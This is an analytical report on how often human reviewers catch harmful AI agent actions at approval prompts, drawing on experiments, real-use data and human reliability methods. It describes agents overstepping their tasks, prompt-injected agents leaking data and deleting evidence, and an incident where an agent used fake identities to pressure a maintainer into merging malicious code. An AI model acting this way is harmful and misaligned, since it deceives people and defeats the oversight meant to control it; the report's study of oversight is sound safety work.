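In Yan's experiment, the participants' only task was to supervise the agent. Yan preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses, exclusion rules and main analyses before collecting the data. The participants, all US residents, received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The agent's day consisted of email, a trip to the airport and evening tidying. Each prompt described an action in plain language, with details such as the recipient, the amount of money or the data involved.

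Besides the 7 overreaching actions, Yan's script contained 11 that the user's task required. The people who had to decide on every action refused 60 per cent of the overreaching actions and about 6 per cent of the required ones. They took an average of 142 seconds to answer all 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. They approved about 73 per cent of requests, far below the 97 per cent in Claude Code, mainly because so many of the requests deserved refusal.

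The catch rate depended on the action. The table also shows refusals by another group, who had set rules in advance and saw a prompt only when their rule for an action was "ask".

| Action beyond the task | Refused by people asked about every action | Refused by people asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 0% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 65% | 39% |
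| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 35% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 26% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 68% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 52% |

Among people asked about every action, the airport call and the public post had catch rates at opposite extremes. The other five actions had catch rates between 65 and 68 per cent, although these actions ranged from making a small purchase to reading private messages.

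These misses differ from those in Anthropic's experiment because Yan's prompt stated plainly that the agent was asking to read private messages. The third of participants who agreed had therefore probably not overlooked anything. They may have thought the action was useful, or not cared because the messages were fictional. Yan measured whether people recognise and enforce the limits of a task. People might more often refuse an attacker's upload of stolen passwords if the prompt described it as clearly, because it would look much less helpful to the user.

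Real consequences might also raise the catch rate. But conditions already favoured the reviewers, because the session was short, the descriptions were easy to understand, and 39 per cent of the requests were overreach. A catch rate of 60 per cent is therefore probably higher than is typical.

The group with standing rules did worse overall, by 20 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). Late in the study, Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone, which weakens the random assignment. Among the participants recruited before that, the gap was 25 points.

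The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt that they usually approved. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without blocking any required ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and 10 chose "never".

Participants approved some actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them how the agent should handle some example actions. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" about an action, left it under an "ask" rule and later saw a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases, and nearly half the group did so at least once. An assessor should therefore give an "ask" rule much less credit than a ban, even when users say they would never permit the action.

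### Finding faults that are hard to see

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately without revealing what is wrong with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find such faults by asking 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automated checks in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a missed requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

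Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). Resolving a defect meant fixing it, which is harder than refusing the work. In four more cases, participants recognised the problem but failed to repair it. Counting those gives 32 of 71 (45 per cent), which is closer to a catch rate.

Most of the misses came from people who did some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, and in 5 of those they looked at the evidence and still didn't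 see the problem. A log showing that a reviewer ran some tests is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer would have caught a fault.

Participants' confidence did little to distinguish the defects they missed from those they resolved. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 misses with a rating, and it was only slightly higher when they had found and fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 minutes for missed ones, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

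The share of defects that participants resolved ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another. Self-described beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round of three tasks to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This feedback probably contributed to the rise, and practice may have too.

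Participants also seemed to check more effectively after the agent visibly failed. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's attention, but only until the agent's next success.

That would be important for approval steps, where a reviewer may see hundreds of good actions between bad ones. But the 9 per cent figure comes from only six people, and fading attention doesn't explain it very well. Participants resolved about 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If attention rose after a failure and then faded, the rate should have fallen back towards 39 per cent, not to 9. Chance, or something about those six people, may account for much of the difference.

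Programmers in this study had minutes to work on each task and could test the code. A reviewer who sees a single command and decides in seconds is much less likely to find the same kind of fault. The 45 per cent figure is more relevant to someone who reviews an agent's finished change before merging it.

Faults can be even harder to detect when an attacker has hidden them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV steered the agent towards a particular job candidate. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak information and delete the evidence. Each person did three of nine such tasks and then said whether anything had seemed unusual.

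Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything when the only warning was a general notice at the start. This rose to 20.0 per cent with a reminder beside every response and 25.0 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output. These rates are high estimates because an answer of "unsure" counted as noticing. Only 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. The differences between warnings are less certain than the low overall rate, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their method but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

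The 8.6 per cent figure measures how often people noticed an attack, not how often they would have refused one, because nobody in that study had to approve or refuse an action. A direct question such as "send this file to this address?" might have made some of the attacks obvious. But when an attack leaves no trace in the prompt, a reviewer has little reason to refuse, so the noticing rate is a better guide than the results from Anthropic or Yan.

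Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found higher rates when people watched an agent use manipulative websites. Their 22 participants viewed recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could skip a task if they disagreed with what it was doing. They avoided the manipulation in 25 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on its type.

The high scores are partly due to the agent. In earlier trials without a person, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Results for those 5 give a better idea of what the person contributed. Under human oversight, the avoidance rates were 82 per cent for a confusingly worded question, 80 per cent for a harmful default setting, 50 per cent for forced disclosure of data, 33 per cent for disguised information and 25 per cent for a page that falsely implied the user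 had to register. These rates are rough because only about 11 people saw each manipulation in this condition.

Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66 per cent of the time when supervising the agent and 59 per cent of the time when doing the tasks themselves. Some avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping the agent for a reason unrelated to the manipulation still prevents the harm, but people are less likely to do so again when the agent behaves as expected.

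### Evidence from real use

Experiments with invented tasks can't show how people behave when their own data is at risk. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions at least involves real users. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts whose holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database. The rate of unrequested harm scored at 7 or above was 6.3 per cent under manual approval and 2.4 per cent under the automated reviewer, and manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity.

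The ratio between those rates is only 2.6, compared with almost 8 in the experiment. If dangerous proposals were equally common in both kinds of session, and the automated reviewer missed 11 per cent of them, as it did in the experiment, people would have missed about 29 per cent and caught about 71 per cent. If the reviewer instead missed 17 per cent, the rate Anthropic measured on real overreach in March, people would have caught 55 per cent. Both catch rates are closer to Yan's result than to Anthropic's 13.6 per cent.

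The way the sessions were selected could produce these numbers without any difference in harm, so they don't establish that people with a stake in the outcome do far better than paid testers. For example, serious harm might occur in 20 of 10,000 manual sessions and 20 of 10,000 automated ones. If the safety systems flag 317 of the manual sessions and 833 of the automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. This could happen if, for instance, blocked attempts tend to trigger a flag. The bias could also run the other way and hide a larger advantage for the automated reviewer.

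Users may also keep manual approval because they work on more fragile systems. Some harmful actions in their sessions may have run under a standing allow rule, so nobody approved them. The flagged sessions are a reason to doubt that the 14 per cent figure applies to every real user, but an assessor can't use them to calculate a replacement for it.

There is also one well-documented case of a person refusing a dangerous contribution from an agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on simulated cyberattacks, with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that one agent went beyond the simulation and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer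 refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the margin was "narrow, resting on human vigilance".

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the contribution contained malware. The agent altered the code and argued with him, and a second fake account joined in to defend it. Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

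A user facing a permission prompt rarely has an outside critic, a safe place to run the code and time to investigate. The maintainer also had less reason to approve, because the code came from a stranger and was not part of a task the maintainer had assigned. The case shows that a human reviewer can stop a determined and deceptive agent, but the conditions were much better than those of most approval steps.

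Another maintainer gave in to a persistent contributor, according to a May 2026 message on the mailing list for developers of Fedora, a Linux-based operating system. The contributor submitted incorrect AI-generated fixes and answered objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The code was faulty, not malicious. Cases like these can't be used to calculate how often reviewers catch malicious contributions, partly because the ones nobody notices are never reported.

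### Why the results differ

No single condition explains the spread in results. Prevalence, the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, could explain the difference between the two direct measurements. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, while 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. But in Yan's group where a model filtered actions first, 7 of the 10 prompts were overreach, and people still refused only 54 per cent of it. Frequent danger also doesn't help people who can't recognise it. In the study by Li and colleagues, every task contained an attack and hardly anyone noticed.

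How visible the harm was explains the low rates in that study and much of the variation between tasks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. It can't explain Anthropic's result, because the danger there was plainly visible. More likely, the prompt interrupted people who were busy with something else, whereas Yan's participants only had to decide. None of these experiments separates the effect of interruption from that of prevalence.

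Expertise helped programmers find defects in code but did not help technical professionals notice a compromised agent, and Yan's lay participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers. An assessor should therefore assume a higher catch rate for expert reviewers only when their expertise is relevant to the particular danger.

Stakes can't explain the differences between the experiments, because no participant in any of them stood to lose anything real. The low stakes may, however, have lowered all the results. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more serious work would have received more checking. The practitioners studied by Salerno and colleagues likewise monitored agents more closely when a task felt riskier, but their monitoring also depended on their trust in the agent, the time available and their fatigue. Important work often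 comes with a trusted agent and a deadline, so high stakes don't guarantee careful review.

For a coding agent that prompts dozens of times a session, the best available starting point is Anthropic's 14 per cent, or 5 per cent if most prompts come late in long sessions. For an agent that occasionally asks lay users questions in plain language, 60 per cent is a reasonable upper estimate, because dangerous requests will be much rarer than 7 in 18. If the prompt doesn't reveal the harm, these figures don't apply, and the lower rates for hidden faults and attacks are the better starting point.

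| Study | Result | Prevalence | Visibility of harm | Expertise | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14% refused; 17% early, 5% after 50 or more prompts | One dangerous command per session | High: the command itself was clearly dangerous | Paid testers | Test environment, no code of their own |
| Yan | 60% refused; 12% to 79% by action | 7 of 18 actions | High: plain description, but the user had to compare it with the task | No software background | Simulated accounts and money |
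| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% resolved, 45% recognised or resolved; 8% to 75% resolved by task | 2 of 6 tasks had silent defects, 2 more had visible ones | Low: the code passed the checks | Programmers, mostly intermediate | Short exercises |
| Tang and colleagues | 25% to 82% avoided where the agent alone had stopped to ask | One manipulation in every task | Mixed: from a default setting to disguised information | General users | Fictional personal data |
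| Li and colleagues | 9% to 25% noticed something, depending on the warning | An attack in every task | Very low: hidden in the agent's sources, memory or tools | Mixed, 39% technical | Simulated jobs |

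## Starting values from human reliability analysis and process safety

The experiments on agent approvals cover coding, personal errands and a few kinds of office work. An assessor rating an agent that pays invoices or adjusts factory equipment has no closely matching catch rate to start from, and may borrow one from an older field. Human reliability analysis has generic error rates for people checking someone else's work. Process safety, which aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has a rule of thumb for people responding to alarms.

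Both starting values credit human approval with far more risk reduction than the measurements on routine agent prompts would support. They were also never meant to replace measurements. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) tells analysts to use better data on human performance wherever they can find it.

### Values for a checker who misses an error

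The best-known checker values come from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote at Sandia. Kelly and Boring list its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), among the three that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used most in 2009. The values below are from the draft (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), which preceded the final edition of 1983. The last column assumes perfect coverage and a perfect stopping rate.

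| Kind of check | Chance of a miss | Range | Catch rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 90% | 10 |
| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 | 80% | 5 |
| Special one-off check | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 95% | 20 |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 99% | 100 |
| Second checker on a routine task | 0.5 | Not given | 50% | 2 |
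| Reader who also checks the other member of a two-person team | 0.5 | Not given | 50% | 2 |

The upper limit of 0.5 for hands-on checks is probably a misprint for 0.05, since it is fifty times the central value. The other ranges are wide enough to change a decision. A routine check without written materials could reduce the risk by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 10, and an assessor who copies the 0.20 without its range hides this uncertainty.

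Bell and Swain, who worked from the 1983 edition, express each range as an error factor. Dividing the central value by the factor gives the lower limit, and multiplying gives the upper limit, so a central value of 0.05 with an error factor of 5 has a range of 0.01 to 0.25. The limits approximate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the error rates analysts would expect across all the situations in which people do the task. Because the limits come from judgement rather than counts of errors, they are not statistical confidence limits. If conditions are worse than those the handbook describes, Bell and Swain advise choosing a value closer to the upper limit.

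### Matching the values to agent approvals

An ordinary permission prompt looks most like a routine check without written materials, which has a miss rate of 0.20, because the reviewer looks at an action someone else has proposed and has no document to compare it with. But Swain and Guttmann assume that the checker can observe the relevant condition without interpreting anything. A reviewer does have to interpret some commands, such as one that deletes branches by matching a pattern.

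The value for checks with written materials, 0.10, fits a clerk who compares each payment an agent proposes with an approved invoice, but not a developer whose only written standard is a one-line request to the agent. It also applies only if people use the document. In a separate table, Swain and Guttmann estimate that half of the time workers fail to use a checklist properly, which means ticking off each step before starting the next. Some reviewers of the draft thought even that estimate was too optimistic.

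A special one-off check has a miss rate of 0.05 because a break in routine makes people more alert. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a supervisor checking a novice. This value might also apply when an agent that has worked alone for weeks asks before changing a production database, or during an unfamiliar agent's first few sessions, but only until the requests become routine.

Hands-on checks have the lowest miss rate, 0.01. For example, a reviewer could run a deletion command in a preview mode that lists the files without removing them, or run suspicious code in an isolated environment, as Sinan Can Demir did before confirming that an agent's contribution was malicious. The check must be able to expose the fault. A torque wrench shows whether a bolt has the right torque, whereas a program can pass a test and still be wrong. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied nearly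 always did some extra checking but still missed 55 per cent of the silent defects, 55 times the handbook's value for active checking.

Swain and Guttmann assume that a second person checking a routine task will miss half of the errors the first checker missed. One person approving payments without written materials would miss 20 per cent of the bad ones, so two people approving in turn would miss 0.20 × 0.5 = 10 per cent. A third approver would not lower this figure, because later checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the job as "make-work".

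The value for a two-person team may suit many coding sessions better than the 0.20 for routine checks. In such a team, one person reads out the instructions and watches while the other carries them out. A developer who directs an agent through a task and approves its commands has much the same role as the person reading. Starting from this value would reduce the expected catch rate from 80 to 50 per cent and the risk reduction factor from 5 to 2.

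None of these values applies to an agent that rereads its own command before running it. Swain and Guttmann recommend little or no credit for people who check their own work.

### Adjusting for the conditions of review

Other methods start with a basic error rate and multiply it when conditions make mistakes more likely. One of the most widely used is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from 1986. Its maximum multipliers include 11 for a shortage of time, 10 for a signal that is hard to distinguish from noise, 4 for a mismatch between perceived and real risk, and 3 for little or no independent checking.

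The analyst judges what proportion *p* of each maximum effect applies, then multiplies the basic error rate by *p* × (*m* − 1) + 1, where *m* is the maximum multiplier. For example, if a task has a basic error rate of 0.02 and the missing check has a maximum multiplier of 3, the full effect raises the rate to 0.06 and half the effect raises it to 0.04.

Adding the check reverses this adjustment, so in HEART an independent check can reduce errors by a factor of at most 3, a credit of 0.67. THERP's values for routine checks give factors of 5 and 10. An assessor could get any of these results for the same approval step, depending on the method used.

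SPAR-H, another method that the NRC uses, can estimate the reviewer's chance of misjudging an action. According to Kelly and Boring's course, it starts with a 0.01 chance of a wrong diagnosis and adjusts it for eight conditions, such as complexity, training and the quality of the display. If three or more conditions are unfavourable, the analyst multiplies all eight ratings together to get *M* and calculates:

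miss rate = 0.01 × *M* ÷ (0.01 × (*M* − 1) + 1)

Suppose a prompt is moderately complex (multiplier 2), the reviewer's written guidance is poor (5), the display is poor (10) and everything else is normal. *M* is then 100 and the miss rate is 50 per cent. If the display is misleading or leaves out necessary information, its multiplier rises to 50, which raises *M* to 500 and the miss rate to 83 per cent.

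An assessor can easily misapply such a method, for example when rating the available time. SPAR-H divides the error rate by 100 if a person has more than half an hour and more than twice the time normally needed. An approval prompt usually stays open for as long as the reviewer likes, so a literal reading would reduce *M* from 100 to 1 and the miss rate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. But the people in Yan's experiment spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it, so an assessor should check how long they take before lowering the error rate.

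For first estimates of human error after an accident has begun, Kelly and Boring's course also recommends a minimum probability of 0.1 for any single action and 0.05 for several human failures combined. Applied to approvals, these minimums would limit the initial risk reduction factor to 10 for one reviewer and 20 for any number of reviewers. Claiming a larger factor would require a detailed analysis.

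### The tenfold allowance for responding to an alarm

Layer of protection analysis is a quick way to judge whether an industrial plant has enough safeguards. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies this by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. For example, a tank's level controller might fail once in 10 years. If the operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm 1 time in 10, and a separate automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100, the tank should overflow about once in 10,000 years.

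Analysts commonly allow a tenfold reduction in risk for a trained operator who responds to an alarm. This convention applies only if the signal is clear and the operator has enough time to understand it and act. The response must not depend on the equipment that failed or on another safeguard that the analyst has already counted. The plant must also test the alarm and the operator's response.

An approval step gives the reviewer time to decide, since the software holds the action until the reviewer answers. But a permission prompt is a much less clear signal than a high-level alarm, which is itself evidence of a problem because it sounds when a measurement has crossed a limit. The prompt appears for both safe and dangerous commands, and the reviewer has to work out which kind each command is. A prompt that appears only when an automated reviewer has flagged something is closer to an alarm.

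The reviewer's independence from the agent is doubtful if the reviewer knows only the information the agent selects. To test its reviewers, a company would have to give them simulated dangerous requests and record how many they refuse. Without such tests, it has no good reason to claim the tenfold reduction.

The allowance also covers more than the operator's judgement. To stop the overflow, the sensor must detect the high level, the alarm must sound, the operator must respond and the valve must close. A tenfold reduction therefore equals a credit of 0.9 for the whole approval step, not a catch rate of 0.9.

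A reliable alarm can reduce the total risk very little if it covers only one kind of failure, as a worked example by Bell and Swain shows. Operators must respond to a small leak of reactor coolant, and nine possible errors give them an 8.2 per cent chance of failing. One of these errors is forgetting to respond to the falling level in a water tank. Bell and Swain add an alarm for that level and assume that ten alarms are sounding at once and the operator has a 5 per cent chance of missing this one. The total chance of failure falls only to 7.3 per cent, a risk reduction factor of 1.12.

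Bell and Swain also recommend leaving such rescues out of the first round of calculations. If an accident sequence is unimportant even without them, it needs no further analysis. This would work well for agents too. An assessor can first estimate the risk with no approval step, then look for a catch rate only for actions where that rate could change the decision.

### Where the checker values came from

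Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on how often checkers in nuclear plants miss errors, so they based the six values in the THERP table on studies of factory inspectors and their own experience in weapons production. The 0.10 for routine checks came from the 1975 reactor safety study, and they kept it because they had "found no data to warrant modification". They derived other values from it, halving it for special checks and doubling it for checks without written materials.

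In the factory studies, inspectors found between 30 and 90 per cent of the defects. They found fewer when 1 per cent or less of the items were defective, when they inspected passively and when they had to look for several types of defect. Swain and Guttmann chose a value at the favourable end of this range because plant checks are usually less passive and the faults are better defined.

That argument points to a higher miss rate for routine agent prompts. The reviewer reads a proposal and clicks, and dangerous requests are rare and varied, from a leaked password to a deleted branch. The inspection studies would therefore suggest a miss rate closer to 0.7 than to 0.1. This is also an extrapolation from the same evidence, but it uses conditions more like those of an approval prompt.

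The miss rate of 0.5 for a second checker seems generous too. In one experiment with electronics workers, the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, and the next two each found about 15 per cent more. If these are percentages of all the defects, the second inspection found about 15 of the remaining 55 and missed about 73 per cent. Swain and Guttmann chose 0.5 even though they thought that these inspectors had tried unusually hard because they saw the experiment as a challenge, and that later checkers in a plant would be less motivated.

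The wider method has had some success in tests. Licence examiners compared a simplified version of THERP with results from requalification exams for reactor operators. The operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, about 1.1 per cent, and the method's average estimate was wrong by about a factor of two, which is quite good for a method built on so little data. But these were practised tasks that trained operators nearly always completed, so an accurate average for them doesn't show that the values for checkers are right. In *Validating THERP*, Shirley, Smidts and colleagues (2015) were still assessing what a full-scale validation would involve. The NRC has since compiled a larger collection of human error data and used it to develop a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA.

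Swain and Guttmann thought their numbers were adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. An assessor can use them in the same way, for example to argue that an approval prompt that previews the affected files reduces risk more than one that doesn't. Using them to claim that a prompt reduces risk by a factor of exactly five is much harder to justify.

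Bell and Swain suggest repeating the calculation with the lower and upper limits. If the result hardly changes, the analyst can use the more cautious set of values for now. If it changes a lot, the analyst needs better data. For an approval without written materials, the limits of 0.10 and 0.9 correspond to credits of 0.9 and 0.1, so most assessments that depend on the credit will need a measurement.

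### How double checks perform at work

The THERP values apply only when someone carries out the check, and Swain and Guttmann saw how easily a check can become a formality. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own instructions and watch the meter while an assembler tightened a part. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be, and the assembler tightened the part while watching the inspector rather than the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a proper check would catch 90 per cent of errors, so an analyst who assumed that figure here would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

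A reviewer does the same thing by asking an agent whether its command is safe and approving it when the agent says yes. The software would still log the command as approved by a person.

At another plant, managers could dock the pay of anyone who worked without the step-by-step procedures, but skilled technicians still took similar shortcuts. They only glanced at the procedures and often had the manual open at the wrong page. The problem diminished only after someone rewrote the procedures to remove unnecessary words.

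More recent evidence from the nuclear industry is similar. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a safety review at a UK nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become superficial. Staff paid little attention, assumed that someone else would find any errors and hesitated to challenge senior colleagues. They also came to take more formal independent checks less seriously. Watson and Sides found no evidence on how effective the industry's standard types of check are, although companies often rely on them in their safety cases. The paper gives no miss rate for the operator, so it doesn't show how often the checks failed.

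Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, described in Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024), found insufficient evidence that double checking was associated with fewer administration errors or less harm than a single check. A 2012 review cited by Watson and Sides reached a similar conclusion.

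These reviews don't show that double checks are useless, because the 2012 review found few good studies and hospitals use the term for quite different procedures. But if a second nurse caught 90 per cent of the errors left by the first, the effect should be visible even in fairly small studies. The lack of a clear result suggests that the benefit in practice is much smaller than the handbook's value for a routine check, or that nurses often don't carry out the check as intended. Either explanation reduces the credit an assessor can give the check, since that credit depends on what the check achieves in normal use.

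The way people do the checks may be part of the difficulty. In an independent double check, two people verify the medicine separately. In a primed check, the first person passes on information that may bias the second, for example by announcing the dose before the second person calculates it. Most approval prompts are closer to a primed check, because the reviewer sees the agent's proposed action before forming a view of what it should be.

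In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people to work in pairs and identify misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants also did better at matching information than at combining and analysing it. A clerk comparing a payment with an invoice is matching information, while a developer deciding whether a command goes beyond the user's request has to analyse it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect a higher catch rate for the clerk than for the developer.

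In the rail simulation, checking was the participants' main job, and interruptions from other events had no measurable effect on their accuracy. For a developer, the check itself interrupts the main job, so this result is compatible with the idea that Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands because the prompts interrupted their work.

### Why routine prompts fall short of the handbook values

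The handbook values imply catch rates of 80 to 95 per cent for routine and special checks by one person. An assessor using these rates would expect 5 to 20 of every 100 dangerous commands that reached a reviewer to run. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate was 13.6 per cent, which means about 86 of every 100 would run.

The two results could both be right if most testers didn't really check the command, because the handbook values assume that the person is paying attention, which software can't enforce. Suppose that people who read a prompt properly refuse 80 per cent of dangerous commands and people who click through refuse none. A catch rate of 13.6 per cent would then mean that only 17 per cent of the testers read the prompt properly. The 17 per cent is only an illustration, because the experiment doesn't show how many testers read the command and decided to allow it anyway.

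Routine agent prompts break several other assumptions behind the values:

- Swain and Guttmann assume that the checker can observe the relevant condition directly. The harm from a command often depends on files, accounts or code that the prompt doesn't show.
- Their favourable miss rate also depends on well-defined faults, like a valve in the wrong position. An agent can cause harm in many ways, and the reviewer doesn't know which one to look for.
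- Bell and Swain assume that workers are qualified and have been in their jobs for at least six months, in a plant with average management controls. Anyone can install an agent and start approving its commands.
- They also exclude sabotage and assume that everyone is trying to act in the plant's interests. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent may design the resulting request to look harmless.
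- Most of the handbook's values concern people who follow rules or procedures. Bell and Swain acknowledge that they had little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making, which is the kind of error a reviewer makes by misjudging a command.

The clerk who compares payments with approved invoices avoids most of these problems. If the clerk actually makes the comparison, 0.10 is a reasonable starting value for the miss rate and 0.5 is a pessimistic one. For a developer who answers a stream of permission prompts, Anthropic's measurement is much closer to the handbook's upper limit of 0.9 for checks without written materials than to the handbook's central value of 0.20.

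## Rare events, repeated prompts and time on task

A catch rate applies to the conditions under which it was measured. In everyday use, dangerous requests are much rarer than in Yan's experiment, and a reviewer may answer dozens of similar prompts over several hours. When dangerous requests are rare, reviewers demand stronger evidence before they refuse one. They also stop reading prompts that keep repeating, and their attention drifts over a long session. An assessor can correct a starting catch rate for each of these effects, but needs to know which ones it already includes.

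### The threshold for refusing

Psychologists analyse rarity with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell danger from safety from their readiness to act on a suspicion. In the standard version, which Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, a single number represents the observer's impression of each case. For a reviewer, that number would be how suspicious a request looks. The numbers for safe requests form one bell curve and those for dangerous requests form another. The curves overlap because some safe requests look more suspicious than some dangerous ones.

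The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). The reviewer refuses any request that looks more suspicious than some threshold. If the curve for safe actions is centred on 0, then:

miss rate = Φ(threshold − d′)

false refusal rate = 1 − Φ(threshold)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Raising the threshold reduces false refusals and increases misses, while a higher d′ allows fewer of both.

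The best threshold depends on the prevalence, *p*, and on the cost of each mistake. A reviewer should refuse when the expected harm from allowing a request exceeds the expected cost of refusing it. This is the case when the impression is sufficiently more likely to come from a dangerous action than from a safe one. The required ratio is (1 − *p*) × cost of a false refusal ÷ (*p* × cost of a miss). For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the actual ratio at suspicion *x* is d′*x* − d′²/2. Setting the two equal and solving for *x* gives:

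threshold = d′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*) × cost of a false refusal ÷ (*p* × cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

The table applies this to a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false refusal | Threshold | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.34 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.50 | 69% | 0.6% |

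The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous requests from safe ones in every row. When 1 per cent of requests are dangerous and a miss is as bad as a false refusal, the best policy misses 90 per cent of the dangerous requests, because a lower threshold for refusal would add more false refusals than catches. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the best policy misses only 26 per cent, but the reviewer then refuses about 12 safe requests for every dangerous one caught.

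Claude Code users refuse about 3 per cent of all prompts, so they can't be refusing 9 per cent of the safe ones. The approval rate alone puts almost no limit on the catch rate, but the approval rate and an estimate of d′ together give a useful upper limit. If reviewers refuse no more than 3 per cent of safe requests, their threshold is at least 1.88, so their catch rate is at most 19 per cent if d′ is 1, 55 per cent if it is 2 and 87 per cent if it is 3.

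The last two rows also show that reviewers can catch a smaller share of dangerous actions when the agent is safer. When prevalence falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the catch rate falls from 74 to 31 per cent. The number of dangerous actions that get through still falls, from about 26 to 7 per 10,000 prompts, but this is because the agent proposes fewer of them. An assessor who keeps last year's catch rate after the vendor has improved the agent would therefore overstate the reviewer's contribution.

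The formula describes an ideal reviewer who knows the prevalence and weighs the consequences correctly. Landy notes that people choose their thresholds poorly when one possibility is much more likely than the other, so experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect.

### Searches for rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in displays somewhat like X-ray images of luggage. Observers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

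In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test by asking people to find a tool among pictures of everyday objects. The table shows results for the ten people who could not change their first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the average error rates.

| Displays with a tool | Missed | False alarms | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
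| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
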